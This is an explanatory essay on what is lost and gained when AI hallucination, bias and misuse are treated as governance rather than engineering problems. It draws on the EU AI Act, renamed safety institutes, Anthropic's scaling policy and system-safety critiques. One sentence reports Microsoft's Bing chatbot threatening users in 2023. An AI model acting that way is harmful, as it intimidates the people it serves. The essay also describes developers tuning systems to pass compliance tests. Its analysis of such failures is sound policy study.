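# When technical AI safety problems are reframed as governance problems: what is lost and what is gained

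## How hallucination, bias and misuse became policy questions

Computer scientists had long studied hallucination, bias and misuse in artificial intelligence (AI) systems as engineering problems. Between 2023 and 2025, governments and companies increasingly handled them through laws, technical standards, audits and company policies. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact; US government guidance calls it confabulation. Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or performs for different groups of people. Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to cause harm, for example to write fraudulent emails or prepare a cyberattack.

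People who work on AI disagree about the effect of treating these problems as policy questions. Some think it drew attention away from causes that only research can remove. Others reply that the problems were social and legal from the start, and that engineers had focused on the part they knew how to measure. A third group takes a middle position, that rules and technical research each fail without the other.

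Reframing a problem changes who must act, what counts as success and which tool people reach for. Under a technical framing, the failure is a property of the model or of its training. Researchers and engineers must act, they succeed when a measured error rate falls, and their tools are training methods, filters and tests. Under a governance framing, the same failure is a matter of duties, oversight and accountability. Now a company, a regulator or a court must act. Success means that someone has met a duty or has answered for breaching it, and the tools are legal duties, standards and audits. (An audit is an examination of a system or company against stated criteria, by someone other than its builders.)

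### A chatbot that invents a refund rule

Suppose an online shop accepts returns for 30 days and answers customers through a chatbot. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A customer asks how long she has to return a coat, and the chatbot tells her 60 days. She sends the coat back on day 45, and the shop refuses to refund her.

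A researcher would first ask how the model produced the sentence. The model builds its reply piece by piece, favouring continuations that are likely given its training and the text it has been given. Plenty of shops allow 60 days, so that figure is likely. If the input doesn't include the shop's own policy, nothing ties the reply to that policy. Even if it does, the model may fail to use it. The researcher could have the system fetch the policy page before it replies, train the model to abstain (decline to answer) when it is unsure, or add a second program that checks each reply against the policy before the customer sees it. She would then test the system on a few thousand refund questions and count both false answers and refusals, because a chatbot could avoid false answers by refusing every question.

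A regulator would first ask who made the statement to the customer, on whose behalf, whether she relied on it and what she lost. (A Canadian tribunal decided a very similar case against an airline in 2024.) The regulator would then ask whether the shop tested the chatbot before launch, kept a record of the conversation and gave customers a way to reach a person. The inquiry would end in a refund, a fine or an order to change the practice.

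A hypothetical example shows how differently a researcher and a regulator can judge the same improvement. Suppose the chatbot answers 50,000 refund questions a month and makes up a rule in 2% of its replies, which misinforms 1,000 people. Better training cuts the rate to 0.2%. The researcher sees a tenfold improvement, but the regulator still sees 100 people a month with the same complaint as the first customer. The shop could satisfy the regulator without changing the model, either by honouring whatever the chatbot promises or by replacing its refund answers with a link to the written policy. Both options would protect customers, but nobody would understand any better why the model made up the rule, and the next business to install the same model would get the same fault. Much of the later disagreement is about how much that matters.

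### From company promises to renamed institutes

The policy response began with voluntary commitments, which seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September. Among other things, they agreed to have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about emerging dangers, and to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. These were mostly measures against misuse, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments.

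In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The United States set up a counterpart inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The European Union went further and adopted a binding law, the AI Act, in June 2024. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the top level consists of nine banned practices. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025; the ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, follows in December 2026. The next level covers high-risk systems, which are used where errors can seriously damage health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. The Commission's case for new legal duties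 starts from a technical limitation. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a rejected applicant may be unable to tell whether the system treated her unfairly. The Commission judged existing law insufficient to address this problem.

The British and American AI safety institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the UK's became the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to a parliamentary committee that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would have a new criminal misuse team and would not focus on bias, which Kyle left to other programmes in his department. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S.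 Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave it the jobs of evaluating "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", under voluntary agreements with developers, and of resisting burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments.

How much the British change altered is debatable. Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as insisting that it had focused on security from the start. But eWeek called the move a significant departure, because the institute's stated goal at its launch had been to explore all the risks, including social harms. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, among others. Hogarth's and eWeek's accounts could both be true, since an institute can have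 a broad stated aim and a narrower practice. Britain certainly gave up a public commitment, but it is harder to say how much work on bias it gave up as well.

Both institutes kept testing models after they were renamed, and the American one moved further away from binding rules, so neither renaming was a move from engineering to regulation. Misuse became a higher priority at both, bias became a lower one or was dropped, and neither Kyle nor Lutnick mentioned hallucination.

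The American centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the change to an executive order of September 2026 that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. The centre's circumstances probably matter more than its name. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

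Bias was a legal matter well before 2023. US law has prohibited employment discrimination since 1964, whether a manager or a program makes the decision, and New York City passed a law on bias audits of hiring software in 2021. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, notes that the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* already treated discrimination and independent audits as safety issues. After 2023, policymakers could extend this existing approach to bias to new systems, but they had much less to build on for hallucination.

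Technical work also continued. OpenAI researchers published a new account of why models hallucinate in September 2025, and the British programme Kyle pointed to supports the development of "socio-technical" remedies for bias. On misuse and security, a draft that NIST (2026) released in November classifies attacks on AI agents and the defences against them. In June NIST (2026) had announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. The proof is pure theory, but it leads to a recommendation about how organisations should behave.

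### How a product law and a risk framework work

The AI Act follows the pattern the EU uses for toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators write requirements in general terms and leave the technical detail to standards. A high-risk AI system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, meaning that it keeps performing when inputs or surroundings change, but the Act does not put a number on either. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations, whose committees draw heavily on industry experts, to write a harmonised standard that spells out what the requirement involves. Once the Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the product complies with the law unless someone shows otherwise.

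Companies may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but they then have to make the whole case themselves. The provider carries out a conformity assessment before sale. Providers may do this internally for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring. An independent body takes part when the AI is inside a product that already needs outside certification, such as many medical devices. National authorities can investigate once the product is on the market.

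The arrangement leaves much of the law's technical meaning to the standard. If the standard contains a usable test for accuracy, engineers and inspectors can both apply it. If it only requires companies to choose a suitable metric and record their reasons, inspectors can check little beyond the paperwork. The standards for the AI Act are late, so it is still largely unclear whether they will contain usable tests.

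A risk-management framework is looser. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and organises the work under four functions. The shop with the chatbot might apply "govern" by naming a person who answers for what the chatbot tells customers, and "map" by listing where the chatbot operates and whom a false reply could hurt. Under "measure", it would run the test with the few thousand refund questions. Under "manage", it would decide whether to repair, restrict or withdraw the system, and keep monitoring afterwards. The framework sets no maximum error rate. The shop chooses its own tolerance, so a careless shop can complete all four steps and still choose a bad tolerance.

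A voluntary framework can still have consequences, however. *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), a guide for banks by the consulting firm Data Science & Engineering Experts, concedes that no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule, then matches the framework's parts one by one to what supervisors already expect. The firm has a service to sell, so it may overstate the framework's importance. But companies commonly do what the guide describes, using the vocabulary of a voluntary document to show that they have met duties from other sources.

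### A disputed boundary

Technical work and governance are mixed together in practice, although the discussion so far assumes they can be told apart. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, a catalogue hosted by MIT, collects 831 measures from 13 documents on how organisations can reduce AI risk. It puts oversight structures and engineering safeguards in separate categories, but draws both from the same documents.

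The word "safety" also has no fixed meaning. Wang calls it a boundary object, a term that lets different communities cooperate without agreeing on a definition. A model could satisfy the 2022 blueprint, which emphasized discrimination and ordinary use, and still be unsafe under a 2024 California bill that was mainly about mass casualties and major financial damage. The reverse could also happen. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made a similar point around the time of the Bletchley summit when she asked whether explicit deepfakes from an abusive partner are not "existential" for the woman they threaten.

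The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, try to settle what the term ought to cover. They compare three conceptions of the field:

- On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. Research on bias then falls at the margin or outside.
- On the Engineering Conception, it is the application of safety engineering's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood. This leaves out many governance proposals, for example licences for models that use a great deal of computing power in training.
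- On the Safety Conception, which they defend, a research project belongs to the field just in case it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a good concept of AI safety should explain what unites the work people already recognise as AI safety, and should also help to reduce harm. The Safety Conception does the first because philosophical work on power-seeking machines and statistical work on unusual inputs share an aim and very little else. They argue that it also does the second, because a field's boundaries influence which projects get priority and which experts policymakers consult, so a narrow definition can leave useful work neglected. This is plausible, though they support it more with argument than with measurement. The British renaming partly fits their worry, since bias was dropped from the remit when the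 name was narrowed, but the government did assign bias to someone else.

Although this definition is broad, they argue that it still excludes quite a lot, including questions about legitimate power and most work on accountability, whose primary aim is justice for people whom AI has harmed. For example, the refund to the customer with the coat repairs a past wrong, so even the broadest of the three conceptions counts it as safety only insofar as having to pay makes the shop more careful. If they are right, the governance framing covers redress for past harm, which safety research was never meant to deliver.

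The boundary is also in dispute within governance. Policies differ in what they protect, who has to manage the risk, how they must do it, and where they intervene between training data and everyday use. Under the July 2023 commitments, developers were to manage risk mainly by testing and securing their models. The AI Act regulates hiring software at the point of use. For the largest general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, it regulates the model itself and requires developers to test it for dangerous weaknesses. US guidance for federal agencies, which the Biden administration issued in 2024 and the Trump administration reissued in 2025, attaches duties to particular uses.

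Critics of model-centred policy object that too much of it consists of technical tests that developers run on their own products, while the harm happens later, in places such as welfare offices and hospital wards. Defenders answer that one repair to a model protects every later user, and that this matters most for misuse. Governments took on responsibility for these problems but, in many cases, kept using the engineers' tools.

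### Four yardsticks

Whether the change was a gain or a loss depends on the measure used. Four measures cover most of what the two sides care about: precision in defining the problem, research effort, adoption in practice, and enforceability.

To describe a failure precisely, people have to state exactly what went wrong and who could have prevented it. An engineer can act on "The chatbot gave a return period that is not in the shop's policy" but not on "The system was not trustworthy." Lawmakers need precision too. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) say in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for policymakers, that interventions are likely to work better the more precisely their makers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it.

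Research effort means the people, money and computing time that go into finding and removing the causes of a problem. It could fall if companies move staff to compliance, or rise if a new duty makes them pay for a fix they had put off. Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening, because companies disclose little about how they divide their staff and published papers cover only part of the work.

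A method protects people only if it is installed, so adoption needs its own measure. For the shop, that measure is whether the check against the refund policy runs on the live chatbot. A manual that describes the check is weak evidence that it runs.

Enforceability depends on whether an outsider can discover a breach and impose consequences for it. With AI, this is usually difficult. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. When President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact in September 2026, the administration did not explain how it would monitor them, ABC News reported. A rule can also be enforceable but do poorly on the other criteria. An inspector could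 easily enforce a duty to keep records of chatbot conversations, but the records alone would not make the answers more accurate. A duty never to state a falsehood would address the failure directly, but no developer yet knows how to build a language model that complies with it.

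## The case that regulation leaves the technical problems unsolved

Some lawyers and computer scientists think that much AI regulation either fails to address the technical problem or demands something nobody can do. For example, an inspector can enforce a duty to keep records, but records do not correct a chatbot's answers. A duty never to state a falsehood would address the answers, but nobody can comply with it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), is one of the most developed versions of this view. They warn that if lawmakers ignore whether companies can comply, the result is "regulation as window dressing" at best, and at worst rules that backfire.

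People who hold this view may still support some regulation. Guha and colleagues, for instance, favour reporting of harmful incidents and more oversight of outside auditors. The case for the view combines four arguments that rest on different premises, so one could be right even if the others are wrong.

### Duties that nobody yet knows how to meet

A legislature can require something that engineers cannot yet do. Guha and colleagues call a proposal technically feasible only if engineers have agreed methods for carrying it out. Many proposals would make companies watermark AI-generated output with a hidden signature, for example, but when Guha and colleagues wrote, experts disputed whether anyone could do this reliably, particularly for text. Requiring every AI system to explain its predictions is also difficult, because existing methods work poorly on the most advanced systems, researchers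 disagree about which methods are right, and making a system explain itself may make it less accurate. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites many critics who think compliance with the EU AI Act depends on solving open problems of this kind.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) expresses a legal requirement for explanations as a pair of numbers (k, δ), where k is how complex the explanation may be and δ is how far it may depart from what the model does. Only some pairs are achievable for a given model, because a short explanation of a complicated model has to leave something out. A rule that covers many models is feasible only if its pair is achievable for every one of them, so the model that is hardest to explain limits what a regulator can require for all of them. A regulator could still require a one-page explanation that matches hiring software's decisions 95%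 of the time, if that is achievable, but could not enforce a demand for "full explainability" with no stated margin of error.

The argument assumes that no adequate method exists when the duty takes effect, and that the duty does not itself lead anyone to invent one. The second assumption is much more doubtful, and some of the best evidence on it comes from rules that a company wrote for itself. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards once its models reached certain levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's replies to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he believes the company's models would not have become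 as hard to trick without the policy or something very like it.

Work on the policy's later stages lost its urgency. Staff understood these stages to require protecting model weights against state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time except by halting or nearly halting development, perhaps for years. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky concludes that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

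If that is right, a duty can produce know-how when the method is within reach, and the argument holds only for duties that require far more than the state of the art allows. But this is one company's experience, and Karnofsky had reason to dwell on the old version's faults because he had pushed for the revision for about a year. A company can also rewrite its own policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. A law would have been harder to escape, which might have produced more effort or more distortion.

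### A test in place of the aim

Regulators who cannot check directly whether a system is safe have to check something else, such as a document or a test score. This exposes them to Goodhart's law. As *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it, once a metric becomes a compliance target, people work towards the metric and lose sight of the outcome behind it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) gives the example of a demographic parity test, which checks whether a system selects the same share of each group. Developers can tune a system to pass while it still discriminates through a proxy such as a postcode. The argument assumes that a system can meet the measure without achieving the aim, and that companies have the means and a reason to exploit this.

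Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, sees a poor stand-in at work in American medical regulation. The Food and Drug Administration's clearance process asks whether a new device resembles an approved one, which is easier to establish than whether it works on patients. Kinne cites a 2025 study of nearly 1,000 AI devices, in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation and recalled devices were disproportionately ones without clinical trials. These figures fit the argument but do not prove it. The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices, and faults in any new product may show up early. The case also concerns a regulator that chose a weak test, whereas Goodhart's law is about companies that exploit one. (Kinne founded a firm with its own method for detecting faulty models.)

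Anthropic's experience is closer to what the argument describes. If the company had found that a model had crossed one of the later thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed them, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, also lists this incentive among the company's reasons for the change. Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to comply with. It says it chose not to because that would have undermined the spirit of the policy, but a company that cared less about the spirit would have had a strong reason to do it.

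### Lost urgency and lost time

People may stop worrying about a technical problem once it is covered by forms, inspections and certificates. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) accepts that audits and documentation can improve accountability, but argues that they also "create a false sense of control". A company that is good at compliance may only be good at managing appearances. This argument depends on executives, lawmakers and funders having limited attention and taking compliance as a sign that someone has solved the problem. It is hard to support with evidence because a loss of urgency leaves few traces.

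One recent resignation shows that a company can produce safety reports without being careful enough. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and wrote in October 2026 that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson blamed the company's culture and its rush from launch to launch, but he did not say that the reports had made anyone complacent.

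Karnofsky's account of a similar document suggests the opposite. Writing a public report on Anthropic's safeguards showed staff where their biggest weaknesses were. When people later proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

The last argument is that compliance may occupy people who would otherwise do research. This matters if the supply of experts is fixed in the short run, the same people do both jobs, and their research would have been worth more. Karnofsky writes that safety-minded staff often do much of the work that a policy like Anthropic's creates, and so may neglect more important work. He also worries that the policy drew security staff towards preventing the theft of model weights and away from duller improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory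 Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the work of Guha and colleagues, adds that licensing could impede useful safety research by placing the greatest burden on organisations with few resources.

However, Karnofsky reports that the same policy led Anthropic to expand its security capacity faster, so the supply of experts was not entirely fixed. Determining whether research lost resources overall would require figures on staff and funding.

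### Building a tool and buying one

These arguments are mostly about companies that develop AI, but many organisations now buy it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) examines the police, who were using AI long before chatbots. To build a program that estimates whether someone will reoffend, developers had to define the task, collect past cases with known outcomes and measure how often the program was wrong, since training consists of reducing that error. They could then break the error rate down by ethnicity or age and test which inputs affected the score. Because the program produced only a score, they could also say where its contribution ended and an officer's responsibility began. So the developers faced questions of accuracy, bias, explanation and accountability, whether or not they thought of them as safety questions.

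A police force that buys a general-purpose model can skip all of this, which makes safety work what Relins and Birks call an "optional, external add-on". An officer can get a summary of a witness statement by writing a prompt, and nobody has to decide beforehand what a correct summary would be. The model might describe one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed", and no error rate would reveal the difference. It will also give fluent reasons for its output on request, although these may have little to do with how it produced that output.

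They argue that the usual remedies do not help much. Official guidance tells forces to have experts evaluate the system, but with general-purpose models this means relying on "expertise that does not yet exist". It also tells them to have a person check the output, but an officer has to read the original statement to find an omission in a summary, and then the summary has saved no time.

This contrast between building and buying is persuasive, though Relins and Birks draw it too sharply. They concede that building narrow tools did not guarantee that they were safe, as the record in criminal justice shows. A buyer can also give a general-purpose model a narrow task and test it. For example, the shop could test its chatbot on a few thousand refund questions. But buying a model, unlike building a narrow tool, doesn't require the buyer to do either.

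A legal duty could supply that pressure, so the paper supports the case for regulation at least as much as the case against it. Relins and Birks want stronger rules than the police have now. They propose a pause on operational use until researchers have developed tests for particular police tasks, and an independent body with the power to decide when the evidence is good enough. Without such a body, they expect a regime that "safety-washes" decisions made for other reasons. They object to existing guidance because it prescribes methods that suited an older technology.

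### Should the science come first?

If rules keep getting ahead of knowledge, one response is to gather the evidence first. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) made this case in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, during the dispute over the California bill on mass casualties. Three of the 17 signatories had also worked on the paper by Guha and colleagues. The group argues that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before lawmakers adopt "highly committal policy", because major legislation passed without a clear understanding of those risks may do more harm than good. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond what existing tools such as search engines already make possible. They also propose a blueprint that matches particular conditions, such as a new capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses, so that people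 who disagree about whether a condition will occur could still agree on how to respond if it does.

As well as calling for delay, Bommasani and colleagues asked for monitoring and early warnings, and said that transparency requirements for advanced models would help researchers analyse risks. But politicians used similar language to resist rules. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed the bill, he said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at Stanford, dismissed action on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem".

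Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect these statements and reply that the evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft repaired its Bing chatbot after it threatened users, but never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make harmful statements about a group, but subtler associations survive the training and are harder to detect. Technology companies also fund or employ many of the researchers, and Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 signatories had industry ties that the statement did not disclose. These ties are a reason to read the statement carefully, but they do not show that its argument is wrong.

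Casper and colleagues also argue that requiring too much evidence before acting prevents people from gathering that evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 such rules, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

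The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues set their high bar only for highly committal policy, and they were open to a registry and incident reports. Much of the remaining dispute is about which rules count as highly committal.

The reply most directly addresses the argument that a stand-in replaces the aim. Nine of the 15 measures require companies to produce documents, which is what critics fear. Casper and colleagues want the public to see redacted versions and courts to compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, so that careless paperwork becomes a legal risk. When they surveyed seven jurisdictions in February 2025, governments had begun to require the documents, but none had given courts this power, one of the main measures meant to make the documents reliable.

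Process rules also avoid part of the feasibility problem, because a company can report how it tests a model without knowing how to make the model safe. The problem remains for labeling AI-generated content, one of the 15 measures, because one method is watermarking, which Guha and colleagues had used as their example of disputed technology. Risk assessments also need tests that work, and Anthropic found that the science of evaluation was not always good enough to determine whether a model had passed one of its thresholds.

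Casper and colleagues answer the objection about lost time only by saying that the burden is light and that leading developers have already promised the most demanding measures. This addresses the size of the burden but not who does the work, and Karnofsky's complaint comes from one of those developers. Casper and colleagues barely discuss complacency, but their position implies that regulation should reduce it, because outsiders should find more to worry about if companies have to publish more about their risks.

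### What each argument predicts

| Argument | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how to meet the duty | Companies comply late or only on paper, and failures become no rarer | Companies develop a new method in order to comply |
| A stand-in replaces the aim | Scores on the required test improve, but independent measures of harm do not | Both improve together |
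| The problem looks settled | Research and public attention decline once a compliance process exists, although the failure is as common as before | Attention holds steady or grows |
| Experts move into paperwork | Researchers take on compliance work and their research output falls | Companies hire extra staff for compliance, and research keeps its people |

A fall in research after a new rule would fit both of the last two arguments. Telling them apart would require knowing what the researchers did instead. If they were filling in risk assessments, the rule had taken up their time, but if they had moved to other research problems, a loss of urgency would be the more likely explanation.

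## The case that these problems were never purely technical

Some writers argue that hallucination, bias and misuse always depended on how people and institutions use AI. On this view, lawmakers who took up these problems were correcting the old mistake of treating them as purely technical. These writers reject the starting point of regulation's critics, who begin with a technical problem that rules may leave unsolved.

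### Two conditions for relying on alignment

Stephen Casper, who also led the work on *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, applies this view to catastrophic risks in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025). He criticizes the field's focus on alignment, by which he means getting AI systems to serve their operators' goals and intentions.

Casper expects advanced AI to spread, as earlier transformative technologies did, rather than come under one coalition's worldwide control. Nuclear weapons could have enabled a form of world control in the 1940s, but no country achieved it. He argues that once many people have advanced AI, it could cause great harm through interactions across society that nobody chose, or through particular people's decisions, with results ranging from accidents to deliberate attacks. Alignment is therefore enough for safety only if system-wide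 effects cause no catastrophe and the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. Casper thinks both conditions are highly uncertain. If the technology spreads, he considers it almost inevitable that some developers will be malicious or reckless.

A model that serves its user perfectly will write 10,000 convincing emails for a fraudster. A developer can train it to refuse, but then what it does depends on the developer's intentions. David Krueger, who also co-wrote *Pitfalls*, makes this point in a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*. He expects something like anarchy if models follow their users, and an extreme concentration of power if they follow their developers.

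Casper compares AI with nuclear technology, where engineers have virtually solved the equivalent of alignment. Power stations reliably make electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities, so the continuing danger of nuclear war is institutional. The comparison illustrates his point well, but it also shows the value of technical work, since he agrees it is good that reactors rarely fail.

He also thinks that progress on alignment can increase some risks, by speeding up AI development and making misuse more harmful. Krueger describes a related mechanism, the "ditch of danger". Companies have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to deploy before it is trustworthy. The shop would not install a refund chatbot that was wrong half the time, but one that was wrong only 2% of the time might seem good enough.

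Casper's argument applies most directly to misuse, where the person in control is by definition not benevolent. It applies least well to hallucination. The shop did not want its chatbot to invent a refund rule, so the chatbot failed at what Casper calls alignment.

### Why a reliable model can be unsafe

An argument from safety engineering covers hallucination better. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts concentrated mainly on technical ways to reduce risk. Dobbe draws on system safety, a discipline that has dealt with the hazards of software-based systems for decades. Its practitioners treat safety as a property of a whole system in use, including its operators, managers, work instructions and surroundings. A model is one component of that system, and engineers cannot tell whether the system is safe by measuring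 how reliable one component is on its own.

Following the engineer Nancy Leveson, Dobbe argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A more accurate facial recognition system, for instance, helps a malicious user marginalise people more effectively. A well-designed system can also stay safe despite errors. Weather models are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews receive real-time measurements and train for sudden changes.

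A hypothetical benefits office pays 10,000 people, 500 of whom receive too much. It installs a model to flag suspicious claims. The model catches 450 of the 500 overpayments and wrongly flags 190 of the 9,500 correct claims, so it classifies 97.6% of claims correctly.

In a well-run office, a caseworker checks all 640 flags before anyone loses money. Suppose this clears all but 10 of the people whom the model flagged by mistake. A badly run office using the same model stops payments as soon as a flag appears and takes four months to hear an appeal, so 190 people who were entitled to their money go without it for months. Halving the false flags would still leave 95 people in that position. Even a perfect model would not make this office safe, because managers could still demand immediate repayment from people the office had overpaid through its own mistake.

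The error rate still matters in the well-run office, however. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of correct claims instead of 2%, caseworkers would face 2,350 flags instead of 640 and might stop checking them properly. Pilots can likewise cope with some bad forecasts, but not too many. Dobbe is right that safety does not require a highly reliable model, but the model usually has to be reliable enough for the people around it to catch its errors.

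Dobbe also criticises the order in which developers work. They usually build a general-purpose model first, then adjust it with human feedback and add filters. He warns that these fixes may be "too little too late", because engineers can work out what safety requires only for a particular use, and should derive the requirements for each component from those for the whole system. Adding layers of software also makes the system harder to understand. If a model will sometimes produce unsafe output whatever its developers do, the organisation using it can either arrange its work so that this output does no harm or not use the model for that work. For many safety-critical jobs, Dobbe would choose a simpler system.

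Dobbe's conclusion that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron goes further than this reasoning allows. If safety is a property of a system in use, a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe, and some systems people build around it could be safe. His better reason for caution is that these models are too complex for anyone to understand fully, but how much danger this creates in a given use is an empirical question.

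It is also hard in practice to decide where to stop when assessing whole systems. *Risk of What* supports extending AI safety to psychological harm, but argues that including systemic harms would overextend safety engineering and defeat its methods for identifying and evaluating risks. The benefits office can trace what happens after a wrong flag, but it would struggle to estimate how automated checks affect public trust in government.

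### The earlier dispute about fairness

Researchers on bias had a similar argument before chatbots became common. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, criticised their own field for treating fairness as a property of a model. Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else. This habit, called abstraction, makes software reusable. But fairness, they argued, is a property of social and legal systems such as courts and workplaces, so applying the word to a tool alone is an "abstraction error". They described five traps that follow from it, each of which could catch the designers of the benefits model:

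- **Framing:** the designers leave out part of the system that determines the outcome, such as the caseworker who acts on a flag.
- **Portability:** they reuse a tool where conditions differ, for instance in a city with other benefit rules.
- **Formalism:** they take a mathematical definition for the whole meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure, context and political dispute.
- **Ripple effect:** they overlook how the tool changes behaviour, as when caseworkers start deferring to the score.
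- **Solutionism:** they never consider whether the best remedy involves technology at all. Clearer claim forms might prevent more overpayments than the model detects.

Selbst and colleagues illustrate the framing trap with software that scores defendants before trial. Its designers might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below a certain level if courts use particular thresholds. But a judge decides who goes free. If she follows the scores only some of the time, the guarantee weakens, and if she overrides them more often for some kinds of defendant, it may be worthless.

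The paper recommends that researchers include at least one social element, such as the judge's decisions, in whatever they model and test. It does not ask them to abandon mathematics, but it warns that they can make a problem look solved by redefining it as one a computer can solve. Critics of regulation worry that compliance paperwork can also make a problem look solved, and a good fairness score could be just as falsely reassuring.

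Institutions can make abstraction errors too. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025), which Dobbe co-wrote, examines a Dutch public employment agency's tender for software to match jobseekers with work. The agency paid close attention to security and privacy, but it set no measure of the quality of the recommendations, specified no way for jobseekers to complain, and did not mention non-discrimination law. A supplier could have met the specification with software that gave useless advice. The system did not yet exist, so the paper identifies gaps rather than actual harm, and the agency may have had a complaints process elsewhere. Still, the missing quality measure is a technical omission that only the agency could have corrected before suppliers started work.

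### What happened in Australia and Amsterdam

Australia's Robodebt scheme closely resembled the badly run benefits office. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* explains that from 2015 the government averaged people's yearly income and compared it with their fortnightly welfare payments. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging would make her appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and she might receive a demand for money she did not owe. The scheme generated many incorrect debt notices before the government scrapped it in May 2020.

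Robodebt is a useful test because it was not technically AI, and its software followed simple rules exactly as its designers had written them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the government used it, produced inaccurate results. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission blamed poor design practices and the suppression of concerns. More reliable code would not have helped, but a simple test of the formula against real payslips would have, if officials had been willing to act on the result.

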